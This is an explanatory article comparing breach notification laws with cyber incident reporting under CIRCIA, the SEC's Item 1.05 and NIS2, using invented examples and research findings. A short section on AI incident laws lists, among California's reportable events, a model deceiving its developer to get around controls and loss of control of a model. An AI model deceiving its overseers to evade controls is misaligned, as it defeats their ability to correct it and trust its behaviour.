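# From breach notification to cyber incident reporting: CIRCIA, the SEC's disclosure rule and NIS2

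## Why reporting duties moved from leaked data to security incidents

Breach notification is a legal duty to tell people, and often a public authority, that their personal data has leaked or gone missing. California passed the first such US state law in 2002. Every other state had followed by 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect with a similar duty. Incident reporting instead requires an organisation to report an event because of what it did to systems or services, whether or not it involved personal data. Three major incident reporting rules date from 2022 and 2023: the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a disclosure rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the EU's NIS2 Directive.

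### Breach notification in the United States

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002), in force since 1 July 2003, applies to state agencies and to anyone doing business in California who owns or licenses computerised personal data. They must report an event if an unauthorised person has acquired, or is reasonably believed to have acquired, unencrypted "personal information". The bill defined this narrowly as a name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence or state identity card number, or a financial account number with any code needed to use it. The theft of a list of names and home addresses would not have required a report.

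The organisation must then tell each affected California resident "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", unless the police need it to wait. The original bill required no notice to a regulator. According to the bill's opening findings, identity theft was growing fast (the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department received 1,932 cases in 2000, more than double the previous year's number), and victims had to act quickly to limit the damage. Someone who gets a letter can close an account or freeze a credit report. According to *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), legislators also intended the cost and embarrassment of sending the letters to push firms to protect data better.

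The duty to notify depends on where the affected person lives, so a retailer in Oregon that loses Californians' data has to write to them. By the end of 2009, 45 states had notification laws. Alabama was the last to adopt one, in 2018, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The IAPP says the laws define personal information narrowly because they grew out of worries about identity theft.

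States have since widened the definitions somewhat. California's now covers medical and health insurance information, biometrics and online login details, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Data breaches* (2025). A business that has to notify more than 500 California residents must also send a sample of the notice to the state's attorney general. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) reports that 36 of 51 jurisdictions (the states plus Washington, DC) require notice to an attorney general or another state agency. Only 20 set a deadline in days for notifying consumers, ranging from 30 to 60 days. California joined them through a 2025 amendment that set a 30-day limit. The Clearinghouse, a consumer group that backed the amendment, estimates that only about a tenth of California notices from 2020 to 2025 would have met that limit, but it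 seems to have counted from the date of the breach, which a firm may not discover for months.

### The GDPR's two notices

European law defines personal data much more broadly, as any information about an identifiable person, and it also defines a breach more broadly. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) that a breach can involve altering personal data, destroying it or losing access to it, as well as theft. Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, therefore causes a personal data breach if it encrypts the only copy of a customer database, even if the attacker never reads the data.

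Article 33, headed *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires the organisation in charge of the data to notify the national data protection authority as soon as it can and, if feasible, within 72 hours of learning of the breach. The only exception is for breaches that are unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Under Article 34, the organisation must also notify the affected people if the risk to them is high, as the lawyer Thomas Helbing summarises in *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*. A deadline like the one in Article 33, together with the moment from which it runs, is a reporting clock.

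Both notices serve the people whose data was breached. The authority can advise the organisation on whether to tell them and can order it to do so, and people who are told can take steps to protect themselves. These duties don't cover every security incident because, as the EDPB states, "not all security incidents are necessarily personal data breaches".

### Did the letters reduce identity theft?

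*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) is the most thorough test of the American laws. It uses roughly two decades of identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission, measured per 100,000 people in each state. States adopted their laws in different years, which let Kesari use a method called staggered synthetic control. For each adopting state, the method takes a weighted average of states without the law, with weights chosen so that the average tracks the adopting state's report rate in the years before adoption. Any gap between the two after adoption is the estimate of the law's effect.

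A state's first, basic notification law was associated with a 5.55 percent fall in identity theft reports, or 4.5 fewer reports per 100,000 people. Requiring firms to notify a state regulator as well was associated with a 9.58 percent fall. Fixed deadlines showed a similar drop of 9.32 percent, but that figure is less reliable because the twins used for comparison matched the real states least closely for that provision. Reports rose by 4.91 percent where states made firms send notices even about breaches that the firms judged low-risk.

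These numbers count reports to an agency, and many victims never report. National firms may also apply the strictest state's rules everywhere, which would hide part of the effect. Romanosky and colleagues had earlier put the reduction at about 6 percent, but a later study by Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler, which Kesari discusses, found no effect on identity-theft reports. Kesari also sees little evidence that the basic laws changed report rates. A small benefit looks plausible, and the evidence is stronger for laws that also involve a regulator.

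### SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline

Identity theft was not the main concern in the two attacks that did most to change American policy. In one of them, in 2020, intruders hid a back door in updates to Orion, a network management program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 customers installed a compromised update, and the intruders used it to get into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. They had been at work for most of the year when FireEye, a security company that was also a victim, discovered the operation and announced it in December.

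FireEye had no general legal duty to tell the government. A 2014 law, which Dixon and Frase (2024) describe in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, did require civilian federal agencies to alert the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to incidents in their own systems. Listed companies owed their investors the usual disclosures, but no disclosure item was specific to cyber incidents. For most private victims, any other duty to report depended on whether the intruders had taken names with Social Security numbers or similar data, and a spy who reads corporate email or copies source code may take none. Kesari's list of famous breaches gives three billion accounts for Yahoo and 147 million records for Equifax, but an unknown number of records for SolarWinds, which suggests that the number of records is the wrong measure of that breach.

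Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 ransomware struck its business computers, and the company shut the pipeline down for five days as a precaution. Filling stations ran dry across the Southeast. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. It told the FBI, and the FBI brought in CISA, whose acting director, Brandon Wales, told a Senate committee days later that the company had not contacted his agency itself. At the time no federal rule obliged a pipeline operator to report a cyberattack to CISA, or to tell it about a ransom. (The Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, imposed a reporting duty on pipelines about three weeks after the attack.)

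State breach notification laws applied to Colonial because the attackers had also taken personal records. In August, three months after the attack, the company wrote to 5,810 current and former employees and members of their families. These laws did not cover the disruption to the fuel supply.

Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* traces CIRCIA to concern, after these two attacks, that voluntary reporting left the government unaware of major incidents. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 then raised fears of attacks on American infrastructure. Kesari therefore classes CIRCIA as mainly a national security law, whereas state breach laws protect consumers. The SEC and the EU wrote their rules for other audiences.

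| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Operators of critical infrastructure in the US | CISA | To let the government see attacks, help victims and warn others |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Companies with reporting duties under US securities law | Investors, through a public filing | To let investors judge what an incident means for the company |
| NIS2 | "Essential" and "important" entities in the EU | A national authority or computer security incident response team (CSIRT) | To help victims and limit disruption to services |

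These duties come on top of breach notification. Helbing points out that if an incident under NIS2 also exposes personal data, the organisation still owes its notice under Article 33 of the GDPR.

### Why AI researchers study cyber reporting

AI policy researchers study this history because the same choice between voluntary and compulsory reporting now arises for AI. Dixon and Frase, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compared incident reporting in health care, transport and cybersecurity to find lessons for AI. In health care, New York's compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a voluntary national system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The voluntary system collects only events that cause death or serious harm, which probably explains some of the gap, but hardly all of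 it. In transport, the US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. After it ordered companies to report such crashes, it recorded 522 in under two years, though this comparison is also loose because it sets investigations against reports. Cybersecurity was the most recent precedent. The field had relied on voluntary sharing, with firms often unsure what they could lawfully share, and was moving to compulsory reports with set contents and deadlines. Dixon and Frase thought AI could make the same move early, though they had no results from the new cyber rules, most of which were too recent. They also found no significant legislative effort in the US to require AI incident reports. California and New York have since passed laws that require some.

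### Two invented examples

Two made-up incidents make it easier to compare the rules.

**Example A.** A listed electricity distributor operates in the US and the EU. On Monday at 10:00, its staff conclude that ransomware has disabled the servers that control its grid. The attack cuts power to 40,000 homes for six hours but affects no personal data. The company pays a ransom on Thursday at 12:00, and on Friday its management judges the incident material. Under US securities law, this means a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important.

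**Example B.** An intruder breaks into an AI developer's systems and copies its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer doesn't know of anyone who has been harmed.

The distributor in Example A owes no notice to anyone under breach notification law. American state laws require notice only when personal information is exposed, and none was. The GDPR also counts lost access to personal data as a breach, so Article 33 might have applied if the servers had held household meter readings. But these servers ran the grid, and the attack did not affect personal data. Neither the number of homes without power nor the ransom matters under either test.

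The state laws still don't require notice in Example B, although it looks more like an ordinary breach because an outsider has taken a valuable file. The file contains model weights, not names paired with Social Security numbers or passwords, and the facts include no theft of customer records.

How the GDPR applies here is less certain. Developers train models on text that contains personal data, and a model can sometimes reproduce pieces of it. The EDPB (2024) considers that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and wants authorities to decide case by case. Earlier that year, Hamburg's data protection authority had concluded that large language models do not store personal data. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* describes the disagreement. Example B assumes that nobody can extract personal data from the weights, so Article 33 does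 not apply. If someone could, the developer might have to notify a data protection authority, but the notice would concern the people whose details are in the training data. What the thief might do with the model would matter only so far as it put those people at risk.

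## CIRCIA: confidential reports to a US security agency

President Biden signed CIRCIA on 15 March 2022. The act sets deadlines of 72 hours for reporting a serious incident and 24 hours for reporting a ransom payment, but leaves CISA to decide the details of who must report and which incidents are serious enough. In April 2024, CISA addressed both questions in a 133-page proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024).

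No one has to file a CIRCIA report yet. Under section 681b of the U.S. Code, where the act is codified, the duties begin only on dates set by the final rule. Congress gave CISA 18 months from the proposal to issue that rule, so it was due in October 2025. CISA missed that deadline and moved the target to May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025), and later to September, as Nextgov reported. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that it was still there on 10 November, and no publication had been reported by early December. Until the final rule takes effect, the details in the proposal are not law and may change. CISA can't change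 the two reporting deadlines, though, because they are in the act.

### Who would have to report

An organisation in a critical infrastructure sector, such as energy, health care or information technology, would become a covered entity if it exceeded the Small Business Administration's size limit for a small business in its industry or met one of 16 sector-based criteria. Many of these criteria cover smaller organisations whose failure would hurt a lot of people. A water system would qualify if it served more than 3,300 people, a hospital if it had at least 100 beds, and a local government if it had at least 50,000 residents.

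The criteria would also cover the companies hit by the two attacks that led to the act. SolarWinds would qualify because it makes software that runs with special privileges on customers' networks, and Colonial Pipeline would qualify because it is a pipeline operator that must already report to the Transportation Security Administration.

The electricity distributor in Example A would almost certainly qualify too, because utilities that must file the Department of Energy's electric emergency form qualify regardless of size.

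### Which incidents would count

Under the proposal, a covered cyber incident has to do actual harm to the security of a system or the information on it, and it has to lead to at least one of these results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in a system or network, meaning that outsiders can read it, someone has altered it, or its owner can't use it
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operational systems
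- a disruption of the organisation's ability to do business, run industrial operations or deliver goods and services
- unauthorised access that came through a cloud provider, another outside company that runs systems or holds data, or a compromised supply chain

Unauthorized access through a supplier is reportable even if it causes no further damage. CISA's examples of reportable incidents include a break-in through a tampered software update "even if no known data exfiltration has been identified", which was the situation of most SolarWinds victims.

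If an organisation shuts down its own operations to contain an attack, as Colonial Pipeline did, the shutdown counts as an effect of the attack.

Organisations don't have to report near misses. For example, they would probably not have to report malicious software that an antivirus program caught before it ran, or a stolen password that was useless without a second login step. They also don't have to report a mere threat to disrupt a system, but they must report any payment they make in response to one.

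Example A is an easy case because CISA lists ransomware that locks an organisation out of its industrial control system as a likely covered incident, and the power cut is also a disruption of service.

### When the clocks start

The 72 hours run from when the organisation "reasonably believes" that a covered cyber incident has occurred. Some companies wanted the period to start only once they had confirmed the incident. CISA rejected this, arguing that Congress would have written "confirmation" if it had meant that. The agency expects technical staff, not executives, to reach a reasonable belief after a preliminary look that takes "hours, not days".

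The 24-hour deadline for reporting a ransom payment starts when the organisation pays, and it applies even if the attack itself was too minor to require a report. CISA treats a payment as made when the money leaves the victim or a third party paying on the victim's behalf. Victims can establish that time more easily than the time the criminals received the money, and using it means CISA gets the report sooner.

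After its first report, the organisation must "promptly" send a supplemental report if it learns something substantial or pays a ransom. This duty lasts until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. For Example A, the timetable looks like this:

| Time | What happens | Effect under CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | Staff conclude that ransomware has disabled the grid servers | The 72-hour clock starts |
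| Thursday 10:00 | | The incident report is due |
| Thursday 12:00 | The company pays the ransom | The 24-hour clock starts |
| Friday 12:00 | | A supplemental report on the payment is due |

Management's decision on Friday that the incident is material doesn't affect the CIRCIA deadline. The Monday starting time could be disputed, though. If a ransom note had appeared on locked screens at 07:00, CISA would probably count from then, because it gives almost exactly that situation as an example of immediate belief.

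The proposal allows a joint report when a company pays within the first 72 hours, but this distributor paid two hours too late. If it had paid at noon on Tuesday, one report by 10:00 on Thursday would have covered both the attack and the payment. If it had sent the money to a negotiator on Wednesday evening, the 24 hours would have started then, even if the gang received nothing until Thursday.

CISA wants the report to say which systems the attack hit, what weakness the attackers used, what defences were in place and who the attackers might be. It also wants copies of any malicious software the company has found and, for a ransom, the amount and the payment instructions. On Thursday the distributor could answer "unknown at this time" to questions it couldn't yet settle, but it would have to send the answers when it found them. CISA wants corrections that materially change its understanding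 of the incident, such as a new kind of consequence or a figure that was wrong by orders of magnitude. The distributor wouldn't have to write again just because the number of homes turned out to be 43,000 instead of 40,000.

The distributor would also have to keep its logs, its messages with the attackers and other evidence for at least two years after its last required report.

### Protection for companies that report

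A company under attack has good reasons to keep quiet, since a regulator might fine it and customers might sue. Congress tried to remove some of those reasons. Under section 681e of the U.S. Code, CIRCIA reports are exempt from federal, state and local public-records laws. CISA must hide the victim's identity when it shares information from a report with other infrastructure operators or the public. It passes the reports to the government agencies responsible for the victim's sector within 24 hours of receiving them.

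A regulator at any level of government may not use information "obtained solely" from a CIRCIA report to take action against the company, unless that regulator lets companies meet its own reporting rules by reporting to CISA. Regulators may use the reports when they write new security rules. Nobody can sue a company merely for filing a report, and neither the report nor drafts written solely to prepare it can be used as evidence in court.

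These protections cover the report much better than the facts in it. Suppose the distributor hires investigators, who find that it had ignored a known weakness for a year. It could not use CIRCIA to keep their findings from people suing it, because the investigators' work had a purpose beyond the CIRCIA report. A state utility regulator that learned of the weakness through its own inquiry could also act on it. Prosecutors have more freedom than regulators, because they may use information from reports to pursue crimes arising out of the incident. CISA explains that an investigator couldn't attach a CIRCIA report to a warrant application but could use the information in it to support one.

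This limit seems sensible, because if filing a report made the underlying facts unusable, companies could file in order to suppress evidence. But because those facts remain usable, a company's lawyers will still worry about what it writes down during an attack, so the act reduces the legal risk of reporting without removing it.

### Enforcement

The act sets no fine for a late or missing report. If CISA has reason to believe that a covered entity failed to report, perhaps because it read about the attack in the news, section 681d of the U.S. Code lets it ask the company for information. If the company gives no adequate answer within 72 hours, CISA's director may issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand the information over. If the company ignores the subpoena, the director can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court to enforce it. The court can punish further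 refusal as contempt.

If the distributor in Example A reported nothing and CISA sent it a request at 09:00 the following Monday, CISA could issue a subpoena no earlier than 09:00 on Thursday, ten days after the attack. Under the proposal, the company would then have seven days to appeal to the director.

That is slow for a system meant to warn others quickly, but companies have a reason to respond before the subpoena. Information a company gives in response to the first request gets the same protection as an ordinary report. Under the proposal, information it gives under subpoena loses that protection, and the act lets the director pass it to regulators or prosecutors if it may justify action against the company. Knowingly false statements can bring criminal penalties, and companies that sell to the government risk losing the right to bid for contracts.

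State and local governments are exempt from these enforcement steps. A city of 50,000 people would have to report, but CISA could not use this section to force it to.

### Cost, and the objections from industry

CISA estimates that the rule would cover 316,244 entities and produce 210,525 reports between 2023 and 2033. It puts the total cost at $2.6 billion, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion. The largest cost for industry would be reading and understanding the rule, followed by keeping records and then writing the reports. About 13 million other organisations would have to spend some time working out that the rule doesn't apply to them.

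These figures are rough. CISA thinks it overcounted the entities because some are counted under more than one criterion, and it chose the period on the assumption that reporting would begin well before it now can. The agency described the rule's benefits, such as earlier warnings, qualitatively.

*CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, a notice from the law firm Wiley, summarizes industry's main complaints. Companies told CISA that the proposal covers too many firms, would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents, requires too much sensitive detail and does too little about overlap with other rules.

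CISA replies that the rule's scope is narrower than the act allows. It argues that it needs reports from many sectors to tell a coordinated campaign from unrelated attacks. That is a good reason to include small water systems and hospitals, but a weaker one for the size test, which covers firms because they are large, whether or not anyone depends on them for something essential.

CISA wrote that it was "less concerned about receiving too many reports" than about getting too few, because software can help it sort through large amounts of data. Its estimate averages more than 50 reports a day, and the average is higher if the years before reporting starts are excluded. Whether CISA can turn these reports into useful warnings depends on its staff and systems, and nobody will know until the reports arrive.

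The complaint about duplication has the most evidence. In its proposal, CISA counts more than three dozen federal requirements to report cyber incidents already in force. The Department of Homeland Security's 2023 report on harmonising them drew on a review of 52 existing or proposed requirements, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline*. The consultant Patrick Miller writes in Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* that a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions. Miller found energy and water operators facing this problem both in a Government Accountability Office panel and in CISA's 2026 town halls on the rule. CISA had planned the town halls for March and April, but a lapse in Homeland Security funding delayed them until June.

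The act exempts a company from reporting to CISA if it must already give another federal agency substantially similar information in a similar time, but only once CISA and the other agency have signed an agreement to share reports. In Example A, the distributor would probably have to report to the Department of Energy as well as CISA. If the two agencies had an agreement, one report could satisfy both. Otherwise, the distributor would have to file twice while trying to get its grid back under control. The exemption doesn't cover notices required by state law.

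The government says it has listened to feedback on the rule. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as saying that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final rule to existing requirements. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) expected CISA's town halls to offer clues about the final rule. The number of sharing agreements in place when reporting begins will show how well the government has harmonized the requirements.

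### State laws on AI incidents

California and New York have taken a similar approach to AI, requiring reports to a government office rather than to the public. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with a very large amount of computing. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but the office must produce an anonymised summary every year, starting in 2027.

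The statute counts four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

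New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, requires reports to be filed within 72 hours with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so neither state has yet had to publish a count of reports.

In Example B, where an intruder copies an AI developer's model weights, SB 53 requires no report because nobody has been killed or injured. If someone later used the stolen model to injure people, the developer would presumably have to report it within 15 days of discovering it, but by then the warning would be of little use.

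CIRCIA might well do better here, although Congress didn't write it for AI. CISA's examples of covered incidents include the deliberate theft of sensitive data, even if no one is hurt. If the developer counted as a covered entity, for instance because it knowingly sold AI services to the federal government, it would probably have to report the theft within 72 hours.

Alejandro Ortega's *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security posed by AI systems* (2025) proposes a federal law for AI that would close the gap. Developers would have to notify a government agency of incidents that threaten national security, and the agency would then help them change their safety and security procedures. The proposal borrows from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Reportable incidents would include precursors, which are events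 that make a disaster more likely even if no harm has followed. The theft of a powerful model's weights would probably count. It would be harder to decide which lesser events should also count, since a broad definition would risk flooding the agency with minor reports, as companies predict will happen to CISA.

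## The SEC's Item 1.05: public disclosure to investors

CIRCIA keeps a victim's report out of public view, but a listed company may also have to disclose the same attack to investors publicly. It does so on Form 8-K, which American listed companies use to announce important events, such as a chief executive's departure, between their regular reports. Item 1.05 of the form covers material cybersecurity incidents.

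The SEC adopted Item 1.05 in July 2023. Larger companies had to comply from 18 December 2023 and smaller ones from June 2024. In the accompanying release, the SEC (2023) argued that companies were telling investors too little, too late and in too many different places. In 2021, companies took an average of 80 days to disclose a breach after discovering it.

### Which incidents count

The rule defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence on a company's information systems that "jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information on them. This is broader than CISA's proposed definition, which requires actual harm. A series of related occurrences can count as one incident, so a company can't avoid disclosure by treating an intruder's repeated small attacks separately.

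The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident includes accidents, so a company that exposes customer data by mistake has had an incident even if no criminal was involved. The definition also covers systems that a company uses but doesn't own, such as a cloud provider's servers.

Companies never disclose most incidents that fit this definition to investors, because they have to disclose only those that are material. The test of whether a reasonable investor would consider the incident important comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. The Court also described a material fact as one that would have significantly changed the total mix of information available to investors.

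When deciding whether an incident is material, companies have to consider lost revenue and repair costs, but also effects that are harder to quantify, such as damage to their reputation, customer relationships or competitive position, and the possibility of lawsuits or investigations. Some commenters wanted a numerical threshold, such as a percentage of revenue. The SEC refused because an incident can seriously damage a company's reputation without meeting any financial threshold. It also expects the same attack to be material for some victims and immaterial for others.

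### Four business days from the decision

A company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. Since management could put off the deadline by putting off the decision, the rule requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The SEC gives two examples of unreasonable delay: postponing the meeting of a board committee that has to make the decision, and rewriting the company's response plan to allow more time. A company also can't wait until it knows the full extent of the damage. If intruders have reached its most important systems, it may already know enough to decide whether the incident is material.

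In Example A, management judges the incident material on Friday, so the filing is due the following Thursday. (A Saturday decision would have the same deadline, because the count would include Monday.) Under CIRCIA, CISA would have received its first report a week earlier.

Taking from Monday to Friday to decide whether the incident was material looks defensible, though taking four weeks would not be. Management knew on Monday that ransomware had disabled the servers controlling the grid, and a court might think that was enough to decide. But management would have needed some time to estimate the costs, and it paid the ransom only on Thursday.

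In the filing, the distributor must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely material effects on the company. It would presumably describe the attack, the power cut and the expected cost. The SEC dropped its plan to make every company state whether the incident was continuing, whether data had been compromised and whether the company had fixed the problem. Companies can also leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder their response. The distributor would have to mention the ransom only if it was material, whereas CISA asks for the amount and the payment instructions in every case.

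If the company doesn't yet know something the item requires, it must say so and amend the filing within four business days of finding out. River Financial Corp filed under Item 1.05 on 25 June 2026 and amended the filing three times in the next five weeks, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a seller of filing data. Outsiders can't easily check whether such amendments are on time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in National Law Review's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), notes that companies don't give the date they learned the new information.

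### Delays for national security

A company can file late if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can grant a final extension of up to 60 days, but only for a risk to national security. After that, only the SEC can grant more time.

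In 2024, the Justice Department let AT&T delay disclosing that hackers had copied call and text records for nearly all its mobile customers. AT&T learned of the theft in April, the department approved delays in May and June, and the company told investors on 12 July.

Banks find the process too slow and too narrow. In *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA) and four other financial trade groups complain that a company must give the FBI or another agency detailed information while it is still working out what happened. The government then has to assess the risk before the four days run out. Most state breach notification laws let the police ask for a delay on broader grounds. The distributor in Example A would have little reason to apply for a delay, since people in 40,000 homes already know that the power went out. It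 might have a case if the attackers had used a flaw that other utilities hadn't yet fixed, but it could also leave the flaw out of the filing.

### What companies have filed

The SEC based its paperwork estimate on 200 filings a year, but Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the first year, found that only 26 companies had reported an incident under Item 1.05, which is reserved for material incidents. Seven of them named a material effect in their first filing, two more did so in an amendment, and the other 17 did not identify any.

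Some of these companies were probably being cautious, since the SEC might punish them for staying silent but probably not for disclosing too much. But investors could no longer assume that a filing under Item 1.05 meant a serious incident. On 21 May 2024 the director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance asked companies to use another item, such as Item 8.01, for incidents they considered immaterial or hadn't yet assessed. Item 8.01 is for other events that a company chooses to disclose, and it has no fixed deadline. If the company later decides that the incident is material, it must still file under Item 1.05 within four business days.

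Companies quickly followed this advice, as Debevoise's counts show:

| Companies disclosing an incident | Before the statement | From the statement to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Under Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Under Item 8.01 (2024 only) | 6 | 28 |

Companies filed roughly five disclosures a month under the two items combined, both before and after the statement. They seem to have changed which item they used without making fewer disclosures.

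SEC staff also sent 14 letters to companies that had filed under Item 1.05, questioning their choice of item or asking for more detail on the effects. AT&T had written that it had not yet determined whether its incident was likely to have a material effect on its finances. It argued that an incident could be material even with no material effects to describe, and the staff disagreed.

Companies have at least filed promptly. Debevoise found that they took a median of 4.5 business days to file after detecting the incident, and an average of 7.88. The distributor in Example A would take eight business days if it filed on the last permitted day. The difference from the 80-day average in 2021 is large enough to suggest that investors now learn of serious incidents sooner, although the figures aren't directly comparable because the 2021 average covers breaches of all kinds.

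### Share prices after a filing

If investors care about these incidents, share prices should fall when companies disclose them. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examined 54 Item 1.05 filings by 36 companies. From the day before the filing to five trading days after it, share prices fell 3.07 percent on average. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.49 percent, while shares in larger companies rose 0.43 percent.

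The study is too simple to support firm conclusions. Block doesn't subtract the movement of the wider market, so some of the fall may have nothing to do with the filings. Block also counts repeat filings by the same company as separate incidents. UnitedHealth has three in the sample, almost certainly about one attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare. Finally, Block sorts companies by their current value, so a company whose shares collapsed after an attack is more likely to be classed as small.

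Kamiya and colleagues (2021), whom the SEC cites, made a better estimate from older data by comparing companies' returns with those of similar shares. In the three days after a cyberattack was announced, the victim's shares did 0.84 percent worse than expected, an average loss of $495 million. This supports the SEC's claim that investors want this information, but it doesn't show that Item 1.05 improved on what companies disclosed before.

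### ALPHV reports its own victim

In November 2023, before the rule took effect, the ransomware group ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, claimed to have stolen data from MeridianLink, a California company that makes lending software for banks and credit unions. When MeridianLink didn't pay, the group filed a complaint through the SEC's website, accusing the company of failing to disclose the attack within four days under Item 1.05, and then published screenshots of the complaint. MeridianLink confirmed the attack but said the disruption had been minimal.

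ALPHV's complaint had no legal basis. Nobody had to file under Item 1.05 until 18 December, and even then the four days would have run from MeridianLink's decision that the attack was material, not from the attack. But even a baseless complaint could embarrass the company or put pressure on ALPHV's next victim. A company that is honestly assessing an incident has little to fear from such a complaint, although its managers may still worry about one during an attack.

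### Enforcement

According to Debevoise, the SEC had brought no cases under the new rule by February 2025. The rule limits the consequences of filing late. A company that misses the deadline keeps its right to use a short registration form when it sells new shares, and failing to file is not by itself fraud under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule.

The SEC punished companies for misleading statements about earlier attacks. Flagstar, a bank, announced in January 2021 that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer information. According to the SEC, the bank had learned the day before that attackers had taken customers' names, Social Security numbers and account details. Flagstar paid $3.5 million in December 2024 without admitting or denying the findings. Two months earlier, four technology companies affected by the SolarWinds attack had agreed to pay almost $7 million in total over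 claims that they had played down the damage.

The SEC's most ambitious case was against SolarWinds itself. In October 2023 it sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about weak security before the attack and about the attack afterwards. It also argued that poor cybersecurity broke a law on internal accounting controls. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected that argument because accounting controls exist to keep financial information accurate. He also dismissed most of the other claims, but a fraud claim about a security statement on SolarWinds's website survived. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 and can't bring the same claims again.

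None of these cases tested the four-day deadline or the duty to decide without unreasonable delay. Companies therefore still have only the SEC's examples as a guide to what counts as unreasonable delay.

### The petition to repeal the item

In May 2025 the five financial trade groups petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, and they repeated the request in their April 2026 letter. They mainly object that public disclosure undermines confidential reporting. Banks must already make at least ten kinds of confidential federal report, which let agencies warn other possible victims before the attackers know they have been noticed. A public filing can alert the attackers and attract others while the company is still vulnerable.

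The SEC had considered this objection in 2023. It replied that CIRCIA helps the government respond to attacks, while Item 1.05 gives investors information they need to value a company, and that a confidential report can't give them that information. It accepted that a filing might tip off attackers, but thought the risk was justified and had already dropped the requirement to disclose the details most useful to them.

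The severity of the conflict depends on the attack. The distributor in Example A reveals little by filing, because the attackers have already demanded a ransom and the public has seen the power cut. A filing could reveal more when spies are quietly reading a company's email, since they may not know that anyone has found them. The Attorney General can delay disclosure in such a case, but only if the company and the government act within days.

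SIFMA also argues that Item 1.05 exposes companies to lawsuits over early statements that prove wrong, and that criminals use it for extortion, as ALPHV tried to do. It thinks Item 8.01 would be enough, and points out that filings under Item 1.05 more than halved in 2025, while companies had made about 50 filings under Item 8.01 since the May 2024 statement. But SEC staff had told companies to use Item 8.01 for immaterial incidents, so the shift is weak evidence that they would disclose material ones voluntarily. And if Debevoise's 28 companies are part of the 50, voluntary filings also slowed after 2024.

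Investors, including the California public employees' pension fund and the Council of Institutional Investors, had written in favour of the item when the SEC proposed it in 2022. Supporters said existing disclosures were inadequate. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, voted against the item. In *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers*, Peirce (2023) wrote that the SEC had failed to explain why the rule was needed.

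The critics have a good case for making the process for delaying disclosure quicker and broader. The case for repeal is weaker, because without Item 1.05 a company could usually choose how long to wait before telling investors about a material attack.

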